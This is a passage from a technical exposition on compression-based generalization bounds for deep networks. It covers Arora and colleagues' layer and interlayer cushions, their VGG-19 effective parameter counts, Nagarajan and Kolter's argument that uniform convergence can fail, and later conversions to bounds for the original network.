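(72 c² L² log(mLh/δ) / ε²) · Σ 1/(μ_i² μ_(i→)²)

parameters, where h is the largest layer width and the sum runs over the layers.

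The proof is by induction on the layers. It shows that after the first i of the L layers are compressed, the vector x_j at every layer j ≥ i has an error of at most (i/L)ε times its length. This holds for i = 0 because nothing has been compressed yet. Compressing each further layer may therefore add an error of at most (ε/L) · ‖x_j‖. With 19 layers and ε = 0.5, that is 2.6% of the vector's length per layer.

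The proof splits the new error in three. One part is what the compression of layer i would cause if no unit switched. To control it, the algorithm runs on layer i with accuracy

ε_i = ε μ_i μ_(i→) / (6cL).

(The paper prints 4 instead of 6 at one point, but its calculation uses 6.) Write x̂_(i−1) for the slightly wrong vector that arrives from the compressed layers below. The four quantities then cancel one after another:

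| What the step uses | Limit on the error at layer j |
|---|---|
| Lemma 2 | (ε μ_i μ_(i→) / 6cL) · ‖J_(i,j)‖_F ‖A_i‖_F ‖φ(x̂_(i−1))‖ |
| The claim for i − 1, by which x̂_(i−1) is at most twice as long as x_(i−1) | (ε μ_i μ_(i→) / 3cL) · ‖J_(i,j)‖_F ‖A_i‖_F ‖x_(i−1)‖ |
| Activation contraction | (ε μ_i μ_(i→) / 3L) · ‖J_(i,j)‖_F ‖A_i‖_F ‖φ(x_(i−1))‖ |
| Layer cushion | (ε μ_(i→) / 3L) · ‖J_(i,j)‖_F ‖x_i‖ |
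| Interlayer cushion | (ε / 3L) · ‖x_j‖ |

The other two parts come from units that switch, before and after the compression of layer i. By the definition of interlayer smoothness, each is at most (ε/ρ) · ‖x_j‖, which is at most (ε/3L) · ‖x_j‖ since ρ ≥ 3L. The three parts add up to at most (ε/L) · ‖x_j‖, as the claim requires.

Layer i needs log(1/η)/ε_i² parameters, where 1/ε_i² is 36c²L²/(ε² μ_i² μ_(i→)²). The proof sets η = δ/(6L²h²m) so that Lemma 2 covers all training examples, layers and units. This makes log(1/η) at most 2 log(mLh/δ), and multiplying 36 by 2 gives the constant 72. The factor L² appears because the proof divides the permitted error equally among L layers, and an error L times smaller takes L² times as many random matrices.

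When μ_(i→) is at its ceiling, the term 1/(μ_i² μ_(i→)²) equals h_i times the noise sensitivity of layer i. For an aligned rank-one matrix, the term is h, and storing the matrix takes 2h numbers. For a rotation, the term is h², which is the full size of the matrix. So the sum of these terms over all layers is a sensible estimate of how many numbers it takes to store the layers.

The factor in front of the sum, however, is large. With 19 layers of 1,000 units, 50,000 examples and δ = 1%, the lemma would require more than 600 million numbers per layer even if c, ε and every μ_i were 1, while the uncompressed matrix has one million. Arora and colleagues leave this factor out of the effective parameter counts they report for VGG-19.

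### How strict the smoothness condition is

For a network with 19 layers, the lemma requires ρ ≥ 57. Arora and colleagues report that 1/ρ is "a small constant" in VGG-19, but that constant may be larger than 1/57.

Their estimate for two neighbouring layers shows what the condition depends on. Let ν be the part of the error that comes from switching units. A unit switches only if the error is larger than its value and has the opposite sign, so ν is never longer than the whole error e. If ν behaves like random noise, ρ is about

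(√h · μ / c) · (‖e‖ / ‖ν‖).

For a layer of 1,000 units with c = 1.4 and the largest possible cushion, μ = 1, the first factor is only about 22, so the condition can hold only if few units switch. If the signal and the error are both Gaussian and the error is 1% as large as the signal, ν is about 20 times shorter than e, and ρ exceeds 57 when μ is above roughly 0.13. A random matrix of this size has a cushion of about 0.03, so here too the condition depends on the larger cushions that come from training.

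"Stronger Generalization Bounds for Deep Nets via a Compression Approach" says the condition could be dropped under the stronger assumption that the deviation shrinks faster than in proportion to the error. Earlier work by Neyshabur and others supports this assumption for a single layer, where the deviation shrinks as the error to the power 1.5. The smoothness ρ would then appear in the bound instead of in a condition.

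### The resulting bound

The last step is to choose ε according to the margin. With ε = γ/(√2 · max‖f(x)‖), where the maximum runs over the training set, compression moves the vector of scores by at most γ/√2, which is too little to overturn a correct answer that f gave with a margin above γ. Inserting the parameter count into the compression theorem gives Theorem 4.1. For any fully connected network with ρ ≥ 3L, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and the compression,

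L₀(f̃) ≤ L̂_γ(f) + Õ( √( c² L² · max‖f(x)‖² · Σ 1/(μ_i² μ_(i→)²) / (γ² m) ) ).

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Arora describes the capacity as depth times activation contraction, divided by the product of layer cushion and interlayer cushion, all squared.

The norm-based bounds have B²∏‖A_i‖² in the numerator, the square of the greatest length the network's output could have. Theorem 4.1 replaces this with max‖f(x)‖², the square of the greatest output length on the training examples. With 19 layers of spectral norm 2, the two can differ by many orders of magnitude. Multiplying the last weight matrix by 10 still leaves the bound unchanged, because ‖f(x)‖ and γ both grow tenfold and the cushions are ratios.

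The compression theorem counts discrete parameters, so the inner products need rounding too. Rounding brings back the product of the layers' norms, but only inside a logarithm, as in parameter counting. Grønlund and colleagues round each inner product up or down at random so that its average stays correct. About h² possible values are then enough, which takes 20 bits per number for layers of 1,000 units.

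The compression framework allows the random initial weights to go into the helper string, which improved the bounds in the experiments of Arora and colleagues. It also allows a small fraction of the training examples to be left out. This can tighten the bound because each cushion is a minimum over the whole training set, so a single unusual image can make it small.

A better method for compressing individual layers would also help. *Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning via Tensor Methods* (2020) compresses weights by decomposing them as tensors, which are arrays with more than two dimensions. It reports stronger compression than Algorithm 1 and notes that one could combine its single-layer properties with the interlayer properties above.

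### Why convolutional layers need a different method

Most layers of VGG-19 are convolutional and hold several numbers, called channels, at each position of an image. Because all positions already share one filter, there is less left to compress.

Running Algorithm 1 separately for every position would make the errors independent, but the layer would need new parameters for each position, and a 32 × 32 image has 1,024 positions. Compressing the filter once and using the result everywhere keeps the number of parameters small, but then the error is the same at every position. The analysis above depends on errors cancelling when a later layer adds them up. If 1,024 errors of size 1 are independent, they mostly cancel and leave a total of about 32, but if they are identical, they can add up to 1,024.

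Arora and colleagues use a compromise called p-wise independence, in which any p of the random objects are independent although the whole collection is not. For example, if a third value records whether two fair coin tosses differ, any two of the three values are independent, but together they determine the third.

Their Algorithm 4 works as follows:

1. Choose p = log(1/η), and choose k in proportion to ⌈κ/s⌉² log²(1/η)/ε². Here κ is the width of the filter and s is the stride, the number of pixels the filter moves between positions.
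2. Pick a random subspace with k · p dimensions in the space of all possible filters.
3. For each position, draw k Gaussian random matrices and project them onto this subspace.
4. Build a compressed filter for the position from these k matrices, as in Algorithm 1.

All the inner products depend only on the original filter's projection onto the subspace, and storing that projection takes kp numbers. With p = 25, a layer with 1,024 positions needs 25 × k parameters instead of 1,024 × k.

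The proof shows that the errors still cancel by bounding the average of the p-th power of their sum. Multiplying out that power gives products that each involve at most p positions, so independence among any p positions is enough. The probability of a large total error is then at most 2^(−p), so p only has to grow like a logarithm.

However, the proof that the filters are p-wise independent has a gap, because it treats drawing vectors inside a random subspace as equivalent to drawing them independently in the whole space. In three dimensions, for example, two independent random lines through the origin meet at less than 30 degrees 13% of the time, but two random lines in a randomly chosen plane do so 33% of the time. The filters therefore share some error from the subspace, and by a rough calculation, the correlation between two positions is about 1/p. This matters little if the positions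 differ in content. But if all 1,024 positions had the same content and the same influence on the output, the total error would be about six times as large as with independent filters, and the theorem below would understate the number of parameters.

The convolutional version also changes the definition of the interlayer cushion, adding a factor of 1/√(n₁n₂) to the left side of the defining inequality for a layer with n₁ × n₂ positions. Without this factor, the cushion could be at most 1/√(h_i n₁n₂), where h_i is now the number of channels, and compressing a small filter could never reach the accuracy that such a small cushion requires. The factor raises the maximum back to 1/√h_i.

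The proof also assumes that no single position dominates. The Jacobian is β-well-distributed if the part for any one position has a Frobenius norm at most β/√(n₁n₂) times that of the whole Jacobian. If every position has equal influence, β is 1. Arora and colleagues estimated β in VGG-19 from randomly chosen pixels and found it close to 1 for almost all layers.

Theorem 5.1 then has the same form and the same condition ρ ≥ 3L as Theorem 4.1, but the sum over the layers becomes

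Σ β² ⌈κ_i/s_i⌉² / (μ_i² μ_(i→)²).

The factor ⌈κ_i/s_i⌉² appears because each input number falls into that many overlapping patches. For the 3 × 3 filters of VGG-19 with stride 1, the factor is 9.

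## How the Arora bound compares with counting parameters

Arora and colleagues calculated their convolutional bound for a trained VGG-19 and got a smaller value than parameter counting gives. But the calculation omits several factors in the theorem, and these determine whether the full bound is smaller.

### The experiment and its baseline

Arora and colleagues trained VGG-19 and AlexNet on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 for 299 epochs, or passes through the data. They used stochastic gradient descent with batches of 128 images, momentum 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. The learning rate started at 0.05 and halved every 30 epochs, and the fully connected layers used dropout. Both networks reached 100% training accuracy, as did a second AlexNet trained on shuffled labels.

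Arora and colleagues compared their bound with four norm-based ones on VGG-19, using the capacity term C that replaces W in √(W/m). Among the older bounds, the formula of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky gave the smallest C, about 10¹⁵, which bounds the gap at about 140,000. This C is far larger than the value from parameter counting on any definition, since the VC dimension of a ReLU network of this size is at most about 14 billion. Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression based bound for non-compressed network*, cite this result as evidence that a simple VC bound can be sharper than norm-based bounds on networks used in practice.

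The baseline labelled "VC dimension" in the comparison is the number of trainable parameters, about 20 million. Arora and colleagues ignore depth and logarithms in every bound they compare, which reduces the VC dimension bound of WL log W to W.

Ignoring these factors is fair to the older bounds. If all layers have similar norms, the formula of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky contains L³, but the version in the comparison contains only L, so it loses a factor of L², as does the new bound. The printed formulas for the older bounds also leave out the squared length of the input, which makes those bounds look better than they are. Ignoring the factors does favour the new bound over parameter counting, which loses only a factor of L and a logarithm. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this and call the comparison with the VC dimension "a bit unfair".

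### The effective parameters of each layer

Arora et al. list the effective number of parameters for seven of the 19 layers. Each entry is c²β²⌈κ/s⌉²/(μ_i² μ_(i→)²), the term the theorem sums over the layers.

| Layer | Weights | Effective parameters | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 | 95% |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 | 437% |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 | 586% |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 | 3.1% |
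| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 | 1.0% |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 | 1.1% |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 | 1.9% |

The seven layers have 6.9 million weights and 4.2 million effective parameters, so the overall saving is modest. Almost all of the 4.2 million comes from layers 4 and 6, which each have several times more effective parameters than weights.

A layer can keep its original weights when compression would make it larger. If layers 4 and 6 do so, the total for the seven layers falls to about 830,000 numbers, which is 12% of the number of weights in those layers. This is still 17 numbers for each training image, and √(830,000/50,000) is about 4. At 8 bits each, the 830,000 numbers would take up 830 kilobytes, whereas a non-vacuous bound needs a model no larger than about 15 kilobytes. The other 12 layers would add to the total.

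The definitions explain the difference between early and late layers. In every layer after the first, the interlayer cushion μ_(i→) is at its ceiling of 1/√h_i. For the 3 × 3 filters of VGG-19, the share in the last column then simplifies to

c²β² / (n μ_i²),

where n is the number of channels that enter the layer. A layer with random weights has a cushion of about 1/√n, so its share is c²β². If half the units are active, c² is about 2, and since β is close to 1 in almost all layers, a random layer would come out at about 200%.

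By this calculation, layers 4 and 6 do worse than random weights. Random filters have cushions about 1.5 and 1.7 times as large, at least for the training image on which the cushion is smallest. In layer 12, the cushion is about 14 times that of a random layer. The whole saving therefore comes from the later layers, which contain most of the parameters and where training has aligned the weights with the signal.

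### Measurements on other networks

*Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning via Tensor Methods* calculates the same quantity for all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, a slightly shallower network of the same family, also trained on CIFAR-10. The pattern is the same. The quantity is between 159% and 2,602% of the layer's true size in the first seven layers, 31% in layer 8, and between 2% and 6% in the last five.

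Here the list covers every convolutional layer, so the sum is more informative than for VGG-19. The effective parameters add up to 22.0 million, but the network has only 14.7 million weights, so the measure as Arora and colleagues define it is worse than counting weights. The seventh layer alone accounts for 15.3 million. If we store the first seven layers in full and compress the other six, the total is 2.5 million, or 17% of the weights. That lowers √(W/m) from 17 to 7.

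The paper's own method decomposes each filter into a sum of simple components and drops the small ones, leaving 7.5 million parameters, about half the original number. This is more than the 2.5 million above, but it is the parameter count of an actual compressed network, with no factors missing. The paper gives a bound of about 12 for a version of VGG-16 with layers built from such components.

Suzuki, Abe and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Pruning*, look for redundancy in the units' activity instead of the weights. If two units respond almost identically to every training image, the network needs only one of them. For each layer they calculate the "degrees of freedom", which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its units vary across the training set. The effective size of a convolutional layer is the degrees of freedom at its input, times the degrees of freedom at its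 output, times the number of positions in the filter. This size cannot exceed the number of weights, because a layer cannot have more degrees of freedom than units.

They compared this count with Arora and colleagues' published figures for six layers of VGG-19. With the new count, layer 6 falls from 3.5 million parameters to about 270,000 and layer 15 from about 27,000 to about 4,000, while layer 9 rises from about 37,000 to 51,000. The six layers together have 415,000 parameters, a tenth of the total from Arora and colleagues' figures. The new count also leaves out depth and logarithmic factors, and its total is still about eight times the number of training images.

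### Putting the missing factors back

The table of effective parameters leaves out the factor max‖f(x)‖²/γ², which compares the longest score vector with the margin. With ten classes, this factor is at least 0.9, because a score vector in which the correct class leads by γ has a squared length of at least 0.9γ². It can easily be larger, since the numerator depends on the training image with the longest score vector, while γ has to be smaller than the margin on nearly all images. If the longest vector is four times γ, the factor is 16, and the seven layers of VGG-19 need at least 2.2 million numbers instead of 830,000, even if we store each layer in whichever form is smaller.

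The dependence on depth weakens the bound more. The theorem multiplies every entry by L², which is 361 for 19 layers, but even the most compressible layer in the table, layer 12, shrinks only by a factor of 104. With L² included, all seven layers would need more numbers after compression than before, so it would be better to leave the network uncompressed and count its parameters.

Compressing only layers 9 to 19 and dividing the permitted error among these 11 layers would reduce the factor from 361 to 121, which is still more than 104.

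To compare the two bounds fairly, we also have to restore the same kinds of factor to parameter counting. The next table does this for δ = 1%, using the seven published layers for the new bound and all 19 layers for parameter counting. The new bound's constants and logarithm come from the lemma for fully connected networks, with the permitted relative error ε set to its maximum of 1.

| Factors included | New bound, 7 layers | Parameter counting, 19 layers |
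|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 million | 20 million |
| Depth | 1.5 billion | 380 million |
| Depth and logarithm | 37 billion | 9 billion |
| Depth, logarithm and constants | 2.7 trillion | at most 14 billion |

The new bound is smaller only in the first row, which is the comparison Arora and colleagues make. In the last row it bounds the gap at about 7,300, before counting the bits for each number, whereas writing down all the weights at 32 bits each gives a bound of 67.

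VGG-19 is mostly convolutional, and the convolutional version of the theorem is looser still. Its proof multiplies the number of parameters by the cube of log₂(1/η), where η is the failure probability allowed for each compression step. With the proof's choice of η, this logarithm is about 51 and its cube about 135,000. If the proof's unspecified constant is 1, the seven layers need about 10¹⁸ parameters, and the bound on the gap is several million. Arora and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the logarithmic factors, so a more careful proof would give a smaller number. *Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning via Tensor Methods* puts their bound for VGG-19 at roughly 10⁵, but gives no calculation.

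Arora and colleagues defend the omission by arguing that the depth and logarithmic factors are probably artefacts of the proof. They note that others had already removed much of the depth dependence from norm-based bounds. This is plausible because the factor L² comes from assuming that the errors of all 19 layers add up in the same direction, and random errors usually partly cancel. But without a proof that the factors can be removed, the effective parameter count is an estimate of what a better theorem might give. Arora and colleagues describe the layer-by-layer figures as qualitative.

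One could test the estimate without improving the theorem by compressing VGG-19 to the sizes in the table, checking how many training images the smaller network still classifies correctly, and applying the finite-class bound to that network. This needs no cushions, because the finite-class bound holds for any classifier on a list fixed in advance. The published experiments measure the cushions and the other stability quantities, not the accuracy of a compressed VGG-19. Even if the smaller network stayed accurate, the bound would be vacuous, because the 830,000 numbers in just seven layers, at 8 bits each, would give a gap of about 7.

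### Whether VGG-19 meets the smoothness condition

The theorem also requires an interlayer smoothness ρ of at least 3L, which is 57 for VGG-19. The description of 1/ρ as a small constant does not show whether the network meets this condition. The condition gets stricter with depth, so a 100-layer network would need a ρ of at least 300.

Arora and colleagues plot the measured smoothness ρ of each layer over the training images. The bound requires ρ to be above 57 for every pair of layers and every training image, so a histogram in which most images meet this condition isn't enough. Images can be left out, but this weakens the bound.

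Suppose ρ were 10. In the proof, units that switch on or off could then add an error of up to 0.2ε at each compressed layer, but the total error allowed per layer is ε/19, or about 0.05ε. After 19 layers the total could be about 4ε. Choosing a smaller ε helps only if the smaller disturbance also switches proportionally fewer units and so raises ρ, because the permitted error shrinks in proportion to ε. A smaller ε also requires more parameters, because the compression must be more accurate. Compressing only the top 11 layers would relax the condition to ρ ≥ 33.

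The published evidence shows that VGG-19 behaves much more like its linear approximation than a worst-case analysis would predict. This supports the general idea of the proof but doesn't establish that the theorem covers VGG-19.

### Test error and shuffled labels

A vacuous bound can still be informative if it moves with the test error. Arora and colleagues calculated theirs throughout the training of VGG-19. After 120 epochs the training error was almost zero, but the test error continued to fall. Their bound fell too, though by less. Parameter counting can't track this change because the number of weights stays the same throughout training. They concluded that the bound "captures part of generalization phenomenon, not all", and that stochastic gradient descent somehow improves the quantities in the bound without explicitly optimising them, which they left to others to explain.

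The comparison shows only the direction of change, because Arora et al. rescaled their bound to the range of the measured error. *Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning via Tensor Methods* has a similar plot for its own bound, which keeps improving after the training error has almost reached zero. That plot divides the bound by 20 and subtracts 0.5 to fit the two curves together, so a bound of 12 on the generalisation gap appears as 0.1.

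The second test is whether the bound is smaller for a network that learned than for one that memorised. The AlexNet trained on true labels has larger layer cushions and smaller activation contraction than the one that memorised, and both differences make the bound smaller. But the comparison covers only one pair of networks and only these two quantities, measured layer by layer. It does not give the full bound for either network.

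A larger experiment supports the same conclusion for compressibility in general. *Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning via Tensor Methods* compares 200 networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels with 200 trained with 50% label noise, all with the same architecture and settings. The tensor method compressed the first group to 32% of their original size on average, and the second to 90%. The measure differs from that of Arora and colleagues, but the result fits their theory, since a network that must fit arbitrary labels has less redundancy to remove.

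These tests are easier than predicting the size of the gap. VGG-19 does well on new images after training on 50,000, so if √(C/m) is the right form of the guarantee, its true C should be well below 50,000. The lowest estimates above are 415,000 for six layers of VGG-19, from the degrees of freedom, and 2.5 million for VGG-16. In both cases most of the total comes from the early layers, where the weights show no useful alignment with the signal and random projection has nothing to remove. The bound also uses very little information about the images, only how their signals pass through the layers, so any regularity that does not show up there cannot lower the count.

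In a 2021 talk, Arora still regarded compression as the right approach. According to the slides, norms are such pessimistic measures of complexity because networks seem to pick up irrelevant information about individual examples during training. This information increases the norms of the weights but is not needed for the task. Arora argued that any estimate of a network's true complexity must therefore involve some form of compression.

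## Whether a guarantee can be given for the original trained network

The compression theorem limits the error of the small network g, but people train and use the large network f. Someone who only wants a guarantee can switch to g. But researchers proposed compression bounds to explain why networks like f, with far more parameters than training examples, do well on new data. A bound on g explains this only if f and g mostly give the same answers on new inputs.

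The definition of compressibility compares the original network f with the compressed network g only on the training inputs, so it doesn't require them to agree elsewhere. Suppose f agrees with g on all 50,000 training images and gives a wrong answer on every other image. The true error of g can then be 5% while that of f is 100%, and the theorem still holds. Nobody expects ordinary training to produce such a network, but a proof of a guarantee for f has to rule it out.

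A natural first step is the inequality

error of f ≤ error of g + probability that f and g give different answers,

where all three terms refer to new data. The compression theorem takes care of the error of g, so the difficulty is the last term. f and g rarely disagree on the training inputs, but training fitted f to exactly those inputs, so they aren't a fair sample for f. The usual way to show that the agreement carries over to new inputs is uniform convergence over a class that contains f. As Suzuki and colleagues note in their 2019 paper, doing this naively gives back the VC bound.

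### Norm-based bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that even a much smaller class, containing only the networks that training is likely to produce, may not avoid this problem. They start from the requirement, which most earlier work had overlooked, that as the training set grows, a bound should shrink at about the same rate as the real gap.

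They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, using fully connected networks with 5 layers of 1,024 units. They trained each network with stochastic gradient descent on one image at a time and stopped when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. This rule makes networks trained on different amounts of data comparable, and it lets the bounds use γ = 10 with only 1% training error. The table shows how each quantity changed with m and the change that rate implies for 16 times as many images. The row for parameter counting follows from its formula.

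| Quantity | Growth with m | With 16 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | m^(−0.43) | 3.3 times smaller |
| Parameter counting | m^(−0.5) | 4 times smaller |
| Distance of the weights from initialisation | at least m^0.4 | 3 times larger |
| Product of spectral norms | about m | 16 times larger |
| Norm-based bounds | at least m^0.68 | 6.6 times larger |

The norm-based bounds in the last row are the two from 2017 that contain the product of spectral norms. They divide by √m, but the norms in the numerator grow faster than √m, so these bounds increase with m. The VC bound's numerator depends only on the architecture, so that bound shrinks at close to the rate of the test error, even though it is far too large.

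Nagarajan and Kolter looked for ways to fix the norm-based bounds. Measuring distance from the centre of the region that training reaches, instead of from the initial weights, still gives a distance that grows with m, because two networks that start from the same weights and train on different samples also end up further apart as m grows. Choosing a larger γ does not remove the growth either. The bounds do behave better with larger batches, so the result depends on the training settings.

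### A linear classifier for which uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that the problem is uniform convergence itself, and support this with an example simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, with D much larger than m. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, so the signal alone determines the label. The noise part is Gaussian, with a squared length of about 32, and is independent of the label.

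The classifier is linear, and its weights start at zero. Training takes one gradient step per example, with learning rate 1, to raise the score of the correct label. The signal weights become 2m·u, and the noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label. The next table shows the score, multiplied by the correct label, when D is 1,000 times m.

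| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 4 | usually between −2 and 2 | right |
| Training input | 4 | about 32 | right |
| Training input with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | wrong |

A new input's noise is almost perpendicular to the noise of every training example, so it hardly affects the score, and the classifier is wrong on about 1 new input in 25,000. The noise weights contain each training input's own noise vector, which adds 32 to that input's score. If we reverse the sign of a training input's noise, the 32 is subtracted instead and the classifier gets the input wrong.

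Reversing the noise of every example in the training set S gives a second set S′. The classifier trained on S misclassifies every example in S′. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ was exactly as likely as S to be drawn as the training set.

This defeats even the most careful use of uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter define its tightest possible form as follows:

1. Choose any collection of training sets that has a total probability of at least 1 − δ.
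2. Run the learning algorithm on each set in the collection, and let H contain only the resulting classifiers.
3. Find the largest difference, in either direction, between the true error of a classifier in H and its error on any training set in the collection.
4. Choose the collection that makes this difference as small as possible.

The collection cannot leave out all the bad sets, because every training set is the bad set for some classifier and the collection can leave out only a fraction δ in total. If δ is at most 1/4, S and S′ are each in the collection with probability at least 3/4, so both are in it with probability at least 1/2. So there is a training set S for which both S and S′ are in the collection, and the classifier has a tiny true error but an error of 100% on S′.

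Their Theorem 3.1 states this for any ε > 0 and any δ up to 1/4. If D is at least a constant times the larger of m ln(m/δ) and m ln(1/ε), then with probability at least 1 − δ the generalisation gap is at most ε, but the tightest two-sided uniform convergence bound over the outputs of the algorithm is at least 1 − ε. This holds for the ordinary error and for a margin loss with γ up to 1. So restricting the class to functions that training finds, the natural response to the random-label experiments, does not help here, even though every classifier in the restricted class has a tiny true error.

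A norm-based bound fails in the same example because it doesn't shrink with more data. The weight vector has length 6√m, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margin is about 36. Leaving out constants, the classical bound for linear classifiers is the product of the two lengths divided by the margin and by √m, which is 0.94 for every m.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training error can lie above or below the true error. On S′ the classifier's error is 100% although its true error is almost zero, so the measured error overestimates the true error. A generalisation guarantee only has to rule out the opposite case, where the training error underestimates the true error. The argument may therefore not apply to a one-sided bound. Nagarajan and Kolter accept this, but they point out that existing techniques bound both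 sides. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, usually stated as one-sided, are subject to the same limit.

The result also doesn't cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, setting the noise weights of the trained network f to zero leaves a classifier g with only a few parameters, a tiny error and a non-vacuous bound. So f is compressible in the sense that matters to Arora and colleagues. Nagarajan and Kolter conclude that nobody can extend this bound to f. That is correct for extensions that rely on two-sided uniform convergence, but it doesn't exclude other ways of comparing f with g.

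### Two spheres and a wide ReLU network

Nagarajan and Kolter also ran an experiment with an ordinary network, since deep networks differ from linear classifiers with artificial noise coordinates. The inputs have 1,000 coordinates. One class is distributed uniformly on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1 with the same centre. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units, which has about 100 million weights, on 4,096 to 65,536 examples. They used the same stopping rule as on MNIST.

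In the two-sphere experiment in "Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning", the test error fell in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of training points. The paper then builds a bad set by moving every training point straight onto the other sphere and swapping its label. This set has the same distribution as the training set because the data are spread uniformly over each sphere. The network misclassified every point in the bad set, even with about 60,000 training points, although it was not trained to do so. Plots of the decision boundary show that near a training point it bends away from that point and past the other sphere, so the nearest point on that sphere falls on the wrong side. Near random test points, the boundary mostly runs between the spheres, as it should.

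The experiment reproduces the mechanism of the linear example in a network that was not designed to fail. However, separating two concentric spheres is still an artificial task, and the argument needs a bad set with the same distribution as the training data, which there is no obvious way to construct for photographs. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that, for deep networks in general, stochastic gradient descent finds a function that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny fluctuations around the training points. They suggest that compression gives better bounds because it removes these fluctuations.

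### Uniform convergence for a surrogate

If the trained function is a simple one plus fluctuations, uniform convergence might still work for the simple part. This is the reply of Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*. They compare f with a surrogate, a second predictor that depends less on the details of the training set, and split the average gap of f into three parts:

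- the true error of f minus the true error of the surrogate,
- the generalisation gap of the surrogate,
- the training error of the surrogate minus the training error of f.

The sum is exactly the gap of f, since everything else cancels. Uniform convergence has to handle only the middle part.

Their main example simplifies one by Nagarajan and Kolter. Each input is a string of 2d bits, and its label shows whether at most half of the bits are 1. The learned classifier is wrong only on inputs made by flipping every bit of one of the m training inputs, and it is right even on those if they are also training inputs. Its true error is at most m/2^(2d), which is negligible. But the set of flipped inputs is as likely to be drawn as the training set, and the classifier gets all of it wrong, so uniform convergence fails as before. The VC dimension of the class is at least m.

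The surrogate discards the first k bits of each training input and redraws them at random for every prediction. On average it has the same true error as f. It no longer reliably errs on the opposites, because it errs on one only if all k redrawn bits match the originals. With 100-bit inputs, 50,000 examples and k = 30, the formula gives a tight bound of about 0.00065 on the gap of f, whereas the bound is vacuous if no bits are discarded.

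They also treat linear regression with noisy labels and more features than examples, where the fitted function f passes through every training point. The surrogate is the function that would be fitted to the same inputs without the label noise. Uniform convergence fails for f but works for the surrogate, provided that the variances of the features decay suitably. The resulting bound shows that the error of f approaches the lowest possible value.

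The split doesn't help if the surrogate ignores the training data altogether. The surrogate's own gap is then zero on average, but its training error exceeds that of f by the gap we wanted to bound. A useful surrogate lies between this extreme and f itself. In both examples, finding one required knowing how the data arise, either which bits are random or what the labels would be without noise. Negrea and colleagues show that uniform convergence can still help explain generalisation, but their method doesn't give a numerical bound for a network trained on photographs.

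### Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura's conversion

Suzuki and colleagues use a similar split for compression bounds. The gap of f equals the gap of g plus the difference between the two gaps. The gap of g is easy to bound because g belongs to a small class. The difference between the gaps should be small if f and g have similar scores, because their errors then vary together from one sample to the next.

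The proof uses local Rademacher complexity, which includes only functions that are small on average. Here these are the differences f − g between networks with similar scores, and small functions can't correlate as strongly with random signs. The proof first shows that if f and g are close on the training set, they are also close on new data, up to a term that depends on the complexity of the differences. It then applies the local measure to the pairs that are close.

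The conversion can give a tighter bound for f than the usual compression bound gives for g. The usual bound includes the average difference r between the scores of f and g on the training set, while the new bound for f includes only r/√m. With m = 50,000 examples and r = 0.1, this term is 0.00045 instead of 0.1, so one can compress the network much more heavily before the compression error matters.

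The initial assumptions are mild. The loss and the activation function must not change faster than their inputs, the inputs must have bounded length, and the outputs must be bounded, which clipping ensures. The difficulty is the complexity of the differences f − g, which depends on the class that contains f. If this class includes every network with the given architecture, the bound again depends on the number of parameters.

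To avoid this, Suzuki and colleagues assume that the trained weight matrices are nearly low-rank. The j-th largest singular value of each matrix must be at most V₀/j^α for some α above 1/2. They support this with measurements on trained networks. The bound then has, up to constants and logarithms, the form

gap ≤ √( L · (number of units) · (2L·V₀·s^(L−1)·B)^(1/α) / m ),

where s is the largest spectral norm that the class allows and B again limits the length of the inputs. The number of units has replaced the number of weights. For 19 layers of 1,000 units that means 19,000 instead of 19 million.

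With 50,000 examples, α = 1 and s, V₀ and B all equal to 1, the formula gives about 17. The corresponding VC bound, √(LW/m), is about 85. If the spectral norms and V₀ are 2 instead of 1, the formula gives about 12,000, because the product of norms is again inside the square root. A refined version replaces that product with the cushions and smoothness that Arora and colleagues measure. Even for very large α, the formula can't fall below 2.7 in this example. The theorem shows that a guarantee for f can depend on how compressible f is, but it doesn't give a non-vacuous guarantee for networks of this size. Its constants are also unspecified, so nobody can calculate the bound exactly.

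### Grønlund and colleagues' conversion

Grønlund and colleagues prove the bound of Arora and colleagues for the original network f. They use the fact that the compression is random and that its accuracy on an input depends only on what happens at that input. The random sign matrices are independent of all the data, so the compression works as well on a new input as on a training input, provided that the layer cushions and the other stability quantities are no worse at the new input.

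They therefore define the cushions and the activation contraction separately for each input, instead of as the worst case over the training set. The compression scheme must satisfy one condition. For any single input whose quantities stay within given thresholds, the compressed network's scores must be within a fraction ε of the original ones, except with probability 1/m over the random matrices. The proof then goes through five steps, with ε = γ/8 and margins divided by the length of the score vector:

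1. Suppose f is wrong on a new input whose quantities are within the thresholds. Compression changes the margin by less than 4ε, so g almost always has a margin of at most 4ε on that input.
2. The true error of f is therefore at most the probability that g has such a small margin on a new input, plus the probability that a new input exceeds the thresholds, plus 1/m.
3. There are few possible networks g for any choice of random matrices. The finite-class argument thus shows that g has small margins about as often on new inputs as on training inputs.
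4. On a training input within the thresholds, g almost never has a margin of at most 4ε unless f has one of at most 8ε, which is γ. This leads back to the training margin loss of f.
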